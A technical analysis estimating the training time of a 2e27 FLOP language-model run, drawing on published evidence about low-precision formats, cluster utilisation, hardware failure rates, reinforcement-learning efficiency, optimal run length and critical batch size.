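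### Evidence for FP4 training

In 2025, Nvidia did the first public FP4 training run on trillions of tokens. It trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an FP8 version. The FP4 model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run, and the gap widened to slightly over 1.5% as the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) came down towards the end. Most benchmark scores hardly changed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The coding average dropped from 59.5% with FP8 to 56.7% with FP4, which Nvidia suspects is noise.

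Training in FP4 needs more safeguards against numerical error than training in FP8. Nvidia found that training diverged when every linear layer ran in FP4, and that the last few layers were responsible. Its method therefore keeps those layers in a higher-precision format. It also rounds each gradient value up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so that rounding errors cancel out on average. Before the multiplications that compute weight gradients, it applies a reversible transformation that spreads outliers across neighbouring values.

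*UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports the effect of some of these protections on a model with 8 billion parameters. The best FP4 run ended with a loss of 2.290, 1.1% higher than the 2.265 reached in BF16. A run with ordinary NVFP4 in all 112 eligible layers, and without the outlier transformation, was unstable and ended at 2.442.

Nvidia has since used NVFP4 to train models that it released. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 12 billion active parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens, or 1.8e24 FLOP. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 55 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, or 6.6e24 FLOP. Nvidia believed the Ultra run was the largest demonstration of stable and accurate NVFP4 training so far, but a 2e27 FLOP run would be about 300 times larger.

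To compare FP4 with BF16, Nvidia took copies of Ultra after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched them to BF16 and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. The FP4 loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than the BF16 copies' loss. This is encouraging, but Nvidia did not train a complete BF16 version, and each copy started with weights from trillions of tokens of FP4 training. The test therefore shows how much loss a late switch recovers, not what BF16 would have achieved from the start. The gap shrank to 0.03% in the third copy, but training was diverging in both versions at the time, so this is weak evidence of FP4's quality.

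Ultra's training diverged twice. Nvidia traced the first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, to engineers' decision to save time by summing the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of 32 bits. BF16 has only 7 mantissa bits, so small contributions disappeared when added to much larger ones. Going back to 32-bit sums fixed the problem. Nvidia never found the cause of the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 didn't stop it, which suggests that FP4 was not the immediate cause. Nvidia restarted from 15 trillion tokens, began lowering the learning rate early and ended the run at 20 trillion.

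| Training run | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Times smaller than 2e27 | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's larger FP8 test | about 21 billion | 0.9 trillion | 1.1e23 | 18,000 | under 0.25% against BF16 |
| DeepSeek-V3, FP8 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3e24 | 600 | no BF16 version |
| Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter FP4 test | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 7.2e23 | 2,800 | about 1.5% against FP8 |
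| Nemotron 3 Ultra, FP4 | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6e24 | 300 | under 0.4% against BF16 copies |

Other FP4 experiments are much smaller or have larger gaps in loss. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extends the format to attention and to the optimizer, which updates the weights. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 64 billion tokens, the loss was 0.84% above BF16. That run took about 1.2e21 FLOP, 1.7 million times less than 2e27. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) tests FP4 formats for Huawei's chips on 50 billion tokens. Training its 30-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes at most 9e21 FLOP, over 200,000 times less than 2e27. The experiments emulate FP4 with BF16 arithmetic, so they test its accuracy but not its speed.

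It is unclear how the gap changes at larger scales. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) fits a trend to models with 10 to 324 million parameters and finds that the gap narrows as compute grows but does not disappear. The paper's improved recipe still had a gap of 1.4% on a mixture-of-experts model with 124 billion parameters. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares recipes on a model with 8 billion parameters and up to 1 trillion tokens. It reports that short tests do not predict accuracy at scale, and it leaves open whether its conclusions apply to larger production runs. Its longest runs used 4.8e22 FLOP, about 40,000 times less than 2e27.

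Closing a gap of even 1% in loss can take many more tokens. In another of Nvidia's 2025 experiments, which trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens, the loss was about 1.5% above BF16 with NVFP4 and 2.5% above it with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 one. If each percentage point requires 36% more tokens, closing a 1.5% gap would require nearly 60% more, which would cancel FP4's speed advantage over FP8. A 0.4% gap would require only 13% more. This conversion is crude because it rests on a single experiment, and each point probably requires a larger increase in a very long run, where additional tokens reduce the loss more slowly. Developers can avoid some of the extra training by switching to BF16 near the end of the run, which Nvidia found reduces the gap.

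### Do frontier laboratories pretrain in FP8?

The largest American laboratories don't disclose the precision of their pretraining runs. Nvidia, which sells the chips that benefit, wrote in 2025 that FP8 training was "now widely adopted", but it did not say by whom. Patel and Nishball attribute their FP8 utilisation figure to "AI labs" without naming any. DeepSeek's published recipe shows that a capable laboratory can train in FP8. But a failed frontier run costs far more than a failed experiment, so a developer may prefer to pay for BF16 rather than risk a method that nobody has publicly tested at that scale.

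Nesov's projections assume that developers will pretrain even their largest models in FP8, which he infers from Nvidia's hardware. The FP8 peak is twice the BF16 peak on Hopper and Blackwell but 4.4 times as high on Rubin, and he takes this as a bet by Nvidia on FP8. The inference makes sense if Nvidia knows what its biggest customers run, since it probably wouldn't have let BF16 fall so far behind if they needed it for their most expensive jobs. Amazon made a similar choice with Trainium3, which is almost four times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, but the ratio on Google's Ironwood is still 2.

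FP8 pretraining at the frontier seems likely, especially on Rubin, but the evidence is indirect because laboratories keep their practice secret. Customers also buy Nvidia's chips to serve models to users, which lower-precision formats speed up too. Nvidia may be trying to move its customers to FP8 rather than following them.

The choice between BF16 and FP8 affects run time more on Rubin than on earlier chips. With 200,000 Rubin chips at 40% utilisation, the run takes 72 days in BF16 and 17 in FP8. If FP8 speeds up only 86% of each training step, the run takes about 25 days and utilisation drops to 27%. An outsider who guesses the format wrongly would then misestimate the run time by a factor of nearly three, compared with 1.75 for Hopper or Blackwell.

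### Comparing FLOP counts across formats

Differences in precision also make published compute figures harder to compare. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 Blackwell chips can do 1e27 FLOP in BF16 or 2e27 in FP8 over 116 days. Forecasters can correctly cite either figure as the cluster's capacity, but the larger one is wrong for a run trained in BF16.

If the developer did train in FP8, the cluster performed twice as many multiplications as in a 1e27 FLOP BF16 run, and it could have put twice as many tokens through a model of the same size. But each multiplication was less accurate, and researchers have no agreed rate for converting FP8 operations into BF16 ones, so it is unsettled whether the run counts as twice as much training. By the crude conversion above, DeepSeek's gap of under 0.25% would take at most 8% more tokens to close, so an FP8 operation may be nearly as useful as a BF16 one, although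 nobody has shown that this holds at 2e27 FLOP.

On 100,000 H100s, a 2e27 FLOP run would take 11 months in FP8 at 35% utilisation, compared with 19 months in BF16 at 40%. The FP8 utilisation is based on Patel and Nishball's estimate that such a cluster can do about 6e26 FP8 FLOP in 100 days. At its FP8 peak of 1.98e20 FLOP/s, the cluster would do 1.71e27 FLOP in that time, so their estimate implies 35% utilisation, the top of the FP8 range they report.

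In BF16, the cluster would perform 3.4e26 FLOP in the same 100 days. Patel and Nishball put GPT-4's training compute at 2.15e25 FLOP in BF16, so the cluster could train a model with 16 times as much compute in BF16. In FP8 it could train one with 28 times as much, if each FP8 operation is counted as equal to a BF16 one.

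## What share of peak speed does a large cluster achieve?

The durations so far assume that a cluster delivers 40% of its peak speed and loses no time to failures. Measured utilisation ranges from under 20% to over 50%, and a cluster of 100,000 chips can lose more than half its time to failures if the software handles them badly.

Utilisation, which most papers call model FLOP utilisation or MFU, is

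utilisation = (operations the model needs per token × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak dense speed per chip)

The peak speed should be the one for the number format the chips use, but *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of training infrastructure, always divides by the BF16 peak. This doubles the apparent utilisation of a run in FP8.

Hardware utilisation also counts repeated work. To save memory, developers often throw away intermediate results from the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 operations per parameter to the usual 6, so a hardware utilisation of 40% corresponds to a model utilisation of 30%. The training-time formula uses model utilisation.

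Goodput instead accounts for lost calendar time. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) defines it as the share of wall-clock time spent on steps that remain in the final training history, so a step repeated after a failure counts only once.

### Where the speed goes

Even a plain matrix multiplication does not reach the rated peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, cites 794.5 teraFLOP/s as the most an H100 can achieve, or 80% of its rated peak. The paper's own training runs on 128 H100s reached 558 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 56% of the rated peak.

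Some of the remaining loss comes from operations that mostly wait for memory, such as normalisation. These operations can also slow other work. Reflection found that its normalisation software took up so much of each chip that data transfers stalled, and replacing it shortened each training step by 10%.

Communication between chips is a larger problem. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta handles it. Chips that split a single matrix must exchange results in every layer and usually wait for them, so engineers connect these chips with the fastest links. Traffic between experts, or between groups of layers, partly overlaps with computation. Copies of the model that train on different data exchange large gradients, but mostly while the chips are computing. The delay between two chips is 7 times as long across racks as within one, 15 times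 as long across zones of a data centre and 30 times as long across buildings. Meta's new communication software shortened training steps by up to 12%.

Mixture-of-experts models need more communication between chips than dense ones, because each mixture-of-experts layer sends every token to the chips that hold its experts and back. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a paper on the carbon emissions of training, cites one study in which this exchange took 34% of the step time and another in which utilisation fell from 32.5% to 27.9%. Uneven loads slow training further, because the other chips have to wait for the busiest one. If the router sends one chip 20% more tokens than average, the expert computation in that layer takes about 20% longer.

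Pipelines cause idle time too. In a pipeline, each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. The last group has nothing to do at the start of a step, and the first group waits for corrections to come back at the end. Engineers reduce these gaps by splitting the batch into M micro-batches and giving each group V separate slices of the model. With P groups, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on Llama 3, gives the ratio of idle to working time as

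(P − 1) / (V × M)

Meta used 16 groups for its 405-billion-parameter model. When it went from 8,192 to 16,384 H100s, it kept the total batch the same, so each copy of the model had 16 sequences per step instead of 32. If each micro-batch was one sequence and each group held eight slices of about one layer, the idle ratio would have risen from 6% to 12%. That would be enough to explain the measured drop in utilisation from 43% to 41%, which Meta attributes to the smaller batch per copy.

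Finally, a step ends only when the slowest chip has finished. Meta found that a single slow chip could hold up thousands of others, and that midday heat changed the speed of the whole run by 1 to 2%. Network congestion can last much longer than a step. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, cites an average of 72 minutes.

### Measured speeds

Few developers publish the utilisation of their large runs. These are the most useful public figures, with the time that 100,000 chips would need at the same speed per chip if nothing failed:

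| Model and type of test | Chips | Format | TeraFLOP/s per chip | Utilisation | Days for 2e27 FLOP on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, full training run | 16,384 H100 | BF16 | 400 | 41% | 579 |
| Llama 3 405B, benchmark | 2,304 H100 | BF16 | 534 | 54% | 433 |
| Meta's dense model with several trillion parameters, short test | 98,304 H100 | Unspecified | 450 | 45% if BF16 | 514 |
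| Beam, full training run | 6,144 GB300 | BF16 | 405 | 18% | 572 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia benchmark | 256 GB300 | Unspecified | 1,648 | 66% if BF16, 33% if FP8 | 140 |
| DeepSeek-V3, earlier Nvidia result | GB200 | Unspecified | 606 | 24% if BF16, 12% if FP8 | 382 |

The Llama 3 run supports the usual assumption of 40% utilisation, at least for a dense model on H100s. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) report a benchmark of the same model in which utilisation stayed near 54% from 576 to 2,304 chips. This is about a third higher than Meta achieved in practice with a similar way of splitting the model. Newer software probably explains part of the difference. On GPT-3, they found that a year of software updates raised utilisation from 34% to 54% on the same 128 H100s.

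The test on 98,304 H100s is the largest of these. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 450 teraFLOP/s per chip across four data centre buildings. If the arithmetic was in BF16, utilisation was at least as high as for Llama 3 on a sixth as many chips. However, the test was short and the model was dense. A sparse model with the same compute budget would have spent more of its time on communication.

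Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, is the best public example of a full training run on Blackwell chips, and its utilisation was discouraging. It reached 21% in steady operation and averaged 18% over all steps. Reflection calculates utilisation from a peak of 2.25e15 FLOP/s per chip, so each GB300 delivered about 405 teraFLOP/s, almost exactly what Meta got from an H100 two years earlier. Goodput was 77%, so the run averaged 14% of peak over its calendar time. At that rate, 200,000 of these chips would need about a year for 2e27 FLOP.

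Other laboratories may do better. Beam was Reflection's first open-weight model, and it has few active parameters, so it does relatively little arithmetic for the time spent moving tokens between experts. The model in the worked example has over 70 times as many active parameters. Reflection also ran its main job on only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the rest as spares or for less important work. With the same policy, a cluster with 200,000 installed chips would use only about 178,000 in the run.

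Nvidia gets four times as much from the same type of chip. Its 2026 result for the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3 is 1,648 teraFLOP/s per GB300, compared with 606 in earlier results on GB200. At these speeds, 100,000 GB300s would finish 2e27 FLOP in 140 days, and 100,000 GB200s would take 382 days. The two chips have the same peak speeds in BF16 and FP8, so in either format most of the improvement must come from software and memory. Nvidia says that software alone made the GB300 system 1.5 times as fast in six months. With JAX, a different software framework, the GB300 reached only 1,025 teraFLOP/s, at which the run would take 226 days. The record of 1,648 teraFLOP/s is probably for FP8, since it is 66% of the BF16 peak, which would be remarkable for a model that requires so much communication between chips.

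A vendor's result on 256 chips is a high estimate of speed, and so gives a low estimate of training time. Nvidia's own engineers tuned the software, and the job fits into about four racks. A benchmark can also leave out the failures, slow restarts and code changes that are unavoidable in a run of several months. Nvidia reports that chips kept 98.5% of their speed when it went from 256 to 1,024. If every further fourfold increase reduced speed by the same 1.5%, 100,000 chips would keep about 94% and take 150 days. But a test on about 14 racks is weak evidence of how 1,400 racks would perform. If a real run instead lost as much speed relative to its benchmark as Llama 3 did, it would take about 185 days, not counting time lost to failures.

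### How often does a large cluster fail?

In ordinary synchronous training, the whole job stops when one chip fails. Engineers or software then replace the faulty machine, and training resumes from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training.

Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. It still spent over 90% of the time on useful training, so an interruption took up at most 17 minutes on average.

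If each chip fails independently at a constant rate, the number of interruptions grows in proportion to the number of chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a cluster with 504 B200 chips, cites evidence from Meta that failures do become more frequent as clusters grow. Four published rates give these intervals between interruptions:

| Basis for the rate | Interruptions per 1,000 chips per day | Interval at 100,000 chips | Interval at 200,000 chips |
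|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's later run on about 32,000 chips | 0.29 | 50 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s | 0.47 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 chips | 0.80 | 18 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Beam on 6,144 GB300s | 0.83 | 17 minutes | 9 minutes |

At the Llama 3 rate, a 116-day run on 200,000 chips would have about 11,000 interruptions. This estimate assumes that interruptions grow in proportion to the number of chips, so it may be too low. Salpekar and colleagues give a rate per chip that is nearly three times as high for 100,000 chips as for 32,000. The rate for the 32,000-chip run assumes eight chips per server.

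Network links alone could cause many failures. *MCCL* cites an estimate that if each link between a chip and its switch lasts five years on average, a 100,000-chip cluster will have its first link failure in less than half an hour.

New hardware adds to the problem. Patel and Nishball wrote in August 2025 that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 NVL72 racks. The copper connections that join the 72 chips were still unreliable after long testing, and operators complained about poor tools for finding faults in them. Patel and Nishball expected considerable progress by the end of that year. Beam shows that a run of several weeks on the closely related GB300 racks is now possible, but Reflection had to recover from 103 interruptions in about 20 days. Infrastructure fixes raised the run's goodput from 73% to 92% for the last fifth of the steps.

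### A small failure model

Let F be the average time between failures, R the time to restart and T the time between checkpoints. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so it costs the restart time plus half a checkpoint interval. When failures are rare,

goodput ≈ 1 − (R + T/2) / F

*FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on fast recovery, gives an example in which a failure every 3 hours, with a checkpoint every 30 minutes, reduces utilisation by 19%. In this formula, that loss corresponds to a restart time of about 19 minutes.

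The approximation breaks down for very large clusters, because the next failure may come during the restart or before the next checkpoint. If failures strike at random and saving takes no time, the exact result is

goodput = (T/F) / (e^(R/F) × (e^(T/F) − 1))

For 200,000 chips, this gives:

| Restart time | Checkpoint interval | Failure every 25 minutes | Every 15 minutes | Every 9 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
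| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 35% | 16% | 4% |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 61% | 43% | 25% |
| 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 80% | 69% | 54% |
| 3 minutes | 1 minute | 87% | 79% | 68% |

With a checkpoint every half hour, which is reasonable on 10,000 chips, a synchronous run on 200,000 chips would make hardly any progress. Saving more often helps a lot, but restart time soon becomes the limit.

Frequent saving no longer has to slow training much. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, saved a checkpoint after every step on 16,384 chips. With a standard method, each save blocked training for 13 seconds and cut the speed by more than half. Their own method blocked training for 0.02 seconds and cut the speed by less than 1%. ByteDance also keeps spare machines ready, and achieved a goodput of 97% over three months on 9,600 chips.

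Restarts are harder to speed up, partly because they take longer in larger clusters. Setting up the connections between chips took Meta 17 seconds with 16,000 chips but about 200 seconds with 98,000. Meta's full restart took up to 10 minutes at that size. With a 10-minute restart and a failure every 18 minutes, the cluster trains for only 8 of every 18 minutes, a goodput of 44%. Counting the steps lost since the last checkpoint would lower this further.

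Meta's solution is to avoid stopping the whole cluster when a chip fails. Salpekar and colleagues divided the 98,304 chips into 12 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. Only the group with the failed chip drops out, and it later copies the current weights from the other groups and rejoins. They calculate a goodput of 80%, assuming a total stall of 3 minutes per failure. That looks slightly optimistic, because in the test the cluster stalled for about 3 minutes when a group dropped out and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. With those stalls, goodput would be about 71%. Meta had identified two causes of unnecessary delay but had not yet repeated the test at full scale with both fixed.

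On 200,000 chips in 24 such groups, if each failure stalled the run for 3 minutes, goodput would be 63% with a failure every 9 minutes and 87% with one every 25 minutes. Google achieved 93% when it trained Gemini 2.5 on several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips each, in more than one data centre, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). It has not said how many pods it used. Google's chips also have optical switches that can route around a failed machine, so the figure may not apply to Nvidia clusters.

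The failure model also leaves out the time a run takes to regain speed after a restart. Beam took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed, a loss that Reflection counts in utilisation rather than goodput. A 200,000-chip cluster that recovered this slowly would rarely reach full speed before the next failure. Meta's groups returned to 450 teraFLOP/s per chip after rejoining, so the slow recovery seems avoidable.

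### Why reinforcement learning uses chips less fully

In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate its answers, one token at a time. For each new token, the chips read the active weights from memory and do only 2 operations with each weight. Generating many answers together lets the chips use each weight they read for all of those answers, but storing the earlier text takes memory, which limits how many answers fit on a chip. The system may also have to wait for long answers, for programs the model runs and for another model to judge the result.

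For Beam, Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks of reinforcement learning, with 3.9 to 5.4 chips generating answers for every chip that trained the model. If training uses each generated token once, the generating chips do a quarter of the total arithmetic with about 80% of the hardware, because generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it. Overall utilisation is then 21% to 27% of the training chips' own utilisation. Reflection reports 13.7% utilisation for a stage of ordinary training on long passages. If the training chips achieved a similar figure during reinforcement learning, the whole system ran at 3 to 4% of peak.

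This rough calculation fits the range that Epoch AI uses. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% for pretraining on H800 chips. For reinforcement learning, they give 5 to 20% in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix. These ranges are assumptions, not measurements, and the inconsistency reflects how little developers have published.

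If half the compute in a 2e27 FLOP run goes to pretraining and half to reinforcement learning, 200,000 B200-class chips finish the pretraining half in 58 days at 40% utilisation. The reinforcement learning half takes 116 days at 20% utilisation, 231 days at 10% and 463 days at 5%. With reinforcement learning at 10%, the whole run takes 289 days, compared with 116 if both halves ran at 40%, and average utilisation is 16%.

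A developer would probably not accept such a long wait. Generating answers doesn't require all the chips to work in step, so other clusters can do much of it. But finishing the second half in 58 days at 10% utilisation would still take 800,000 chips across all clusters. An estimate based only on total FLOP can therefore be badly wrong for a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

### The effect on a 2e27 FLOP run

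For pretraining alone, in BF16 on 200,000 B200-class chips, the run takes this many days:

| Utilisation | Goodput 100% | 90% | 80% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 231 | 257 | 289 | 386 |
| 30% | 154 | 171 | 193 | 257 |
| 40% | 116 | 129 | 145 | 193 |
| 50% | 93 | 103 | 116 | 154 |

The evidence best supports a utilisation of 30 to 40% for an experienced laboratory. Llama 3 reached about 40% in a complete run, and Meta's later test suggests that a dense model can sustain this on nearly 100,000 chips. However, a frontier model is likely to be a mixture of experts, and these usually achieve lower utilisation. Only benchmarks on at most a few thousand chips support a figure of 50%. Judging by Beam, 20% is realistic for a developer's first large run on new hardware, though it would be pessimistic for a company that has trained many models of this kind.

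Goodput of 80 to 90% seems achievable with 200,000 chips, but only if the run can continue when some chips fail. Nobody has published a measurement at that size. Together, these ranges give a training time of 129 to 193 days, so the baseline of 116 days is somewhat optimistic for BF16. Training in FP8 could bring the time below 116 days.

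## How short or how long can the run be?

The sensible range for a 2e27 FLOP run is roughly one to nine months, although both ends are uncertain. The training-time formula sets no such limits. It allows 1,000 B200-class chips to finish the run in 63 years, or 23 million to finish it in a day, but neither would work in practice. Chips and training methods improve so quickly that a competitor could start decades after the 63-year run began and still finish first. In the one-day run, each chip would have so little to do at a time that it would mostly wait for data from other chips.

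### Why a later start can win

Suppose a developer has a fixed sum to spend on chips and wants the best possible model by a deadline T. Starting early leaves more time for training, but waiting lets the developer buy better chips. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) treats this as an optimisation problem.

Let H(t) be the computing speed that a dollar buys at time t, growing exponentially at a rate g:

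H(t) = H₀ × e^(gt)

A run that starts at time S keeps its original chips, so by the deadline each dollar has paid for this much computation:

F(S) = H(S) × (T − S)

A later start increases the first factor and reduces the second. The derivative with respect to S is H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1], which is zero when

T − S = 1/g

The best length is therefore one divided by the growth rate, whatever the budget or deadline. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues put the growth of chip price-performance at 0.281 per year, which gives 3.6 years. Training methods also improve, and a method that needs half the computation for the same result has the same effect as a chip twice as fast, so the two growth rates are added together. With the 2022 estimate of 0.541 per year for methods, the best length falls to 1.2 years.

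Epoch AI updated these rates in 2025 and now estimates that methods improve 3x a year and price-performance 1.35x. The combined rate is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 per year, so the best run length is 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch's 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because methods could be improving anywhere from 2x to 6x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of that improvement between about 2.8x and 4x a year, which would make the best length 9.0 months at the low end and 7.1 months at the high end.

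A developer that starts the run on 100,000 H100s needs 19 months to finish it. A competitor with the same budget could wait 10.4 months and train for the remaining 8.6. At Epoch's rates, the competitor's chips would do only 59% as many operations, about 1.2e27 FLOP, but better methods would make each operation count for 2.6 times as much. The 19-month run is therefore possible, but the competitor would end up with the equivalent of 1.5 times as much computation and a better model.

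Missing the 8.6-month optimum by a few months makes little difference. A run of 6 or 12 months achieves about 94% of the best result per dollar, and a run of 4 months achieves about 80%.

Dividing the chip-months by 8.6 months gives the smallest sensible cluster for 2e27 FLOP, about 220,000 H100s or 88,000 B200-class chips. Epoch's interval gives a range of 54,000 to 125,000 B200-class chips. Training in FP8, with the speed-up of 1.75 estimated earlier, would lower the central figure from 88,000 to about 50,000. In BF16, failures raise it from 88,000 to 104,000 at a goodput of 85%.

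Frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020, according to Epoch's analysis of 38 large language models. If this continues, they will reach the limit on run length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stop lengthening, developers would need to add chips faster to keep up the same growth.

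### Do developers plan runs this way?

Past runs suggest that developers don't plan their training the way the model predicts. A 2023 test of the model used 95 training runs with known lengths and chips. The longest took six months, which is within all but the strictest of the model's limits. But the average run used a type of chip that was 2.5 years old and offered about half as much speed per dollar as the best one available. The model also predicts that developers with longer runs will settle for less cost-effective chips, but there was no sign of this in most years. Longer runs did much more computation per dollar, so many developers could have got more for their money by training longer.

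Some of the model's assumptions are also unrealistic. New chips come out every year or two, so waiting a few months often brings no better hardware. Chips also keep some of their value after a run, which makes it less wasteful to buy many of them for a short run. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said they didn't plan around future hardware because improvements were too hard to predict.

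An Epoch researcher replied that the argument still gives a plausible upper bound. As he understands it, developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. Sevilla and colleagues had already argued that the limit can hold even if laboratories don't plan as the model describes, because those that train for much longer or shorter than the optimum will fall behind. This seems a reasonable defence of the limit, but not of the model as a description of how developers decide. The limit is also hard to test because few runs have come near it.

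Developers can also add chips during a run. Sevilla and colleagues show that if budgets grow and only hardware improves, a developer who can add chips has no reason to wait for a bigger budget, so the best length is again one divided by the hardware growth rate. Epoch's 2025 update leaves out growing budgets partly for this reason.

When methods improve too, growing budgets still favour a later start. Chips bought during the run have to use the method chosen at the start, so starting later lets them use a better one. Epoch added this case to the 2022 article in May 2026 and found a best length of 10.2 months with the old growth rates. Solving the same equation with the 2025 rates, and the 2022 estimate for investment growth, gives about 6.6 months, so 8.6 months may be too long for a developer whose budget is growing that fast.

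However, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* pointed out that developers can improve the learning method partway through a run by resuming from a checkpoint. If they could adopt every improvement this way, only hardware progress would matter, and the limit would be 3.3 years at the 2025 rate of progress. A new way of updating the weights may be easy to adopt, but a new network design often means starting again, so the real limit is probably much closer to the shorter figures.

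Adding chips during the run also reduces the number a developer needs on the first day. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If one developer's cluster grew at that rate, it could start the run with 56,000 B200-class chips and complete 2e27 FLOP after 8.6 months, when it would have 131,000 chips. This is optimistic, since the record has passed between different sites and owners.

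### How steps limit a short run

Sevilla and colleagues note that their model doesn't apply to a developer who rents a small part of a large supply of chips. Such a developer would do best to wait and then train very briefly on as many chips as possible. They can't do this because training happens in steps, and each step depends on the one before.

In each step, the cluster processes a batch of text and updates the weights once. The simplest way to use more chips is data parallelism. Engineers give each group of chips a complete copy of the model and a different part of the batch. Each group computes gradients from its own text. The groups then add these up and all make the same update. They need the new weights before they can process the next batch, so the steps cannot run at the same time:

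training time = (training tokens / tokens per batch) × time per step

The worked example trains on 200 trillion tokens, which takes 2 million steps at 100 million tokens per batch. The run lasts 23 days if each step takes 1 second, and 139 days if each takes 6 seconds. Llama 3 405B took about 6 seconds per step on 16,384 H100s, with a batch of 16 million tokens.

Each of the 2 million steps requires 1e21 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, a million B200-class chips can do this in 1 second, the baseline cluster of 200,000 in 5 seconds, and 167,000 in 6 seconds. To finish sooner, a developer has to process more tokens per step or make each step faster.

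### How large can a batch be?

The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the best direction in which to change the weights. Averaging over a larger batch makes the estimate less noisy. While the noise is large, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps needed. Once the estimate is accurate, a larger batch mostly wastes computation.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off with a formula from earlier work by McCandlish and colleagues. Let D_min be the fewest tokens that can reach a certain loss, S_min the fewest steps, and B the batch size. The critical batch size B_crit is D_min / S_min, and reaching the loss then takes

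tokens = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

At the critical batch size, training needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. Tripling the batch from there doubles the tokens but reduces the steps by only a third. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) warns that training with the largest practical batch can be a mistake if that batch exceeds the critical size.

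Bergsma and colleagues find that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens and doesn't depend on model size. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* extrapolates their result to 1.1 billion tokens per batch for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens. By the square-root rule, the critical batch size for a run on 200 trillion tokens would be about 350 million tokens.

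Another fit, by Zhang and colleagues, gives only 120 million, but most of the difference comes from their defining the critical batch as the one that needs 20% more tokens than the minimum, rather than 100% more. By the formula above, that batch is a fifth of B_crit, or 70 million tokens using the first estimate. With the same definition, the two fits therefore differ by a factor of 1.7, which is fairly good agreement for such a long extrapolation. The largest run that Bergsma and colleagues describe used about 100 billion tokens, 2,000 times fewer than the worked example.

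With a critical size of 350 million, the options for 200 trillion tokens are:

| Tokens per batch | Steps | Days at 1 second per step | Days at 6 seconds | B200-class chips for 1-second steps | Tokens needed above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 12.5 million | 145 | 868 | 160,000 | 5% |
| 50 million | 4 million | 46 | 278 | 500,000 | 14% |
| 100 million | 2 million | 23 | 139 | 1 million | 29% |
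| 350 million | 0.57 million | 7 | 40 | 3.5 million | 100% |

The last column shows how much computation is wasted when larger batches are used to shorten the run. A run of 2e27 FLOP with 100 million tokens per batch gives the same result as a run of about 1.55e27 FLOP with very small batches. At 350 million tokens per batch, half of the computation is wasted compared with very small batches.

A developer can also shorten the run by training a smaller model on more text, which raises the critical batch size and reduces the compute needed per token. Bergsma and colleagues find that such models can reach a given loss faster than models trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter. In the worked example, increasing the tokens per active parameter from 120 to 240 would raise the critical batch size by about 19%. If the developer had enough chips to use the larger batch, the run would be about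 16% shorter for the same total FLOP.

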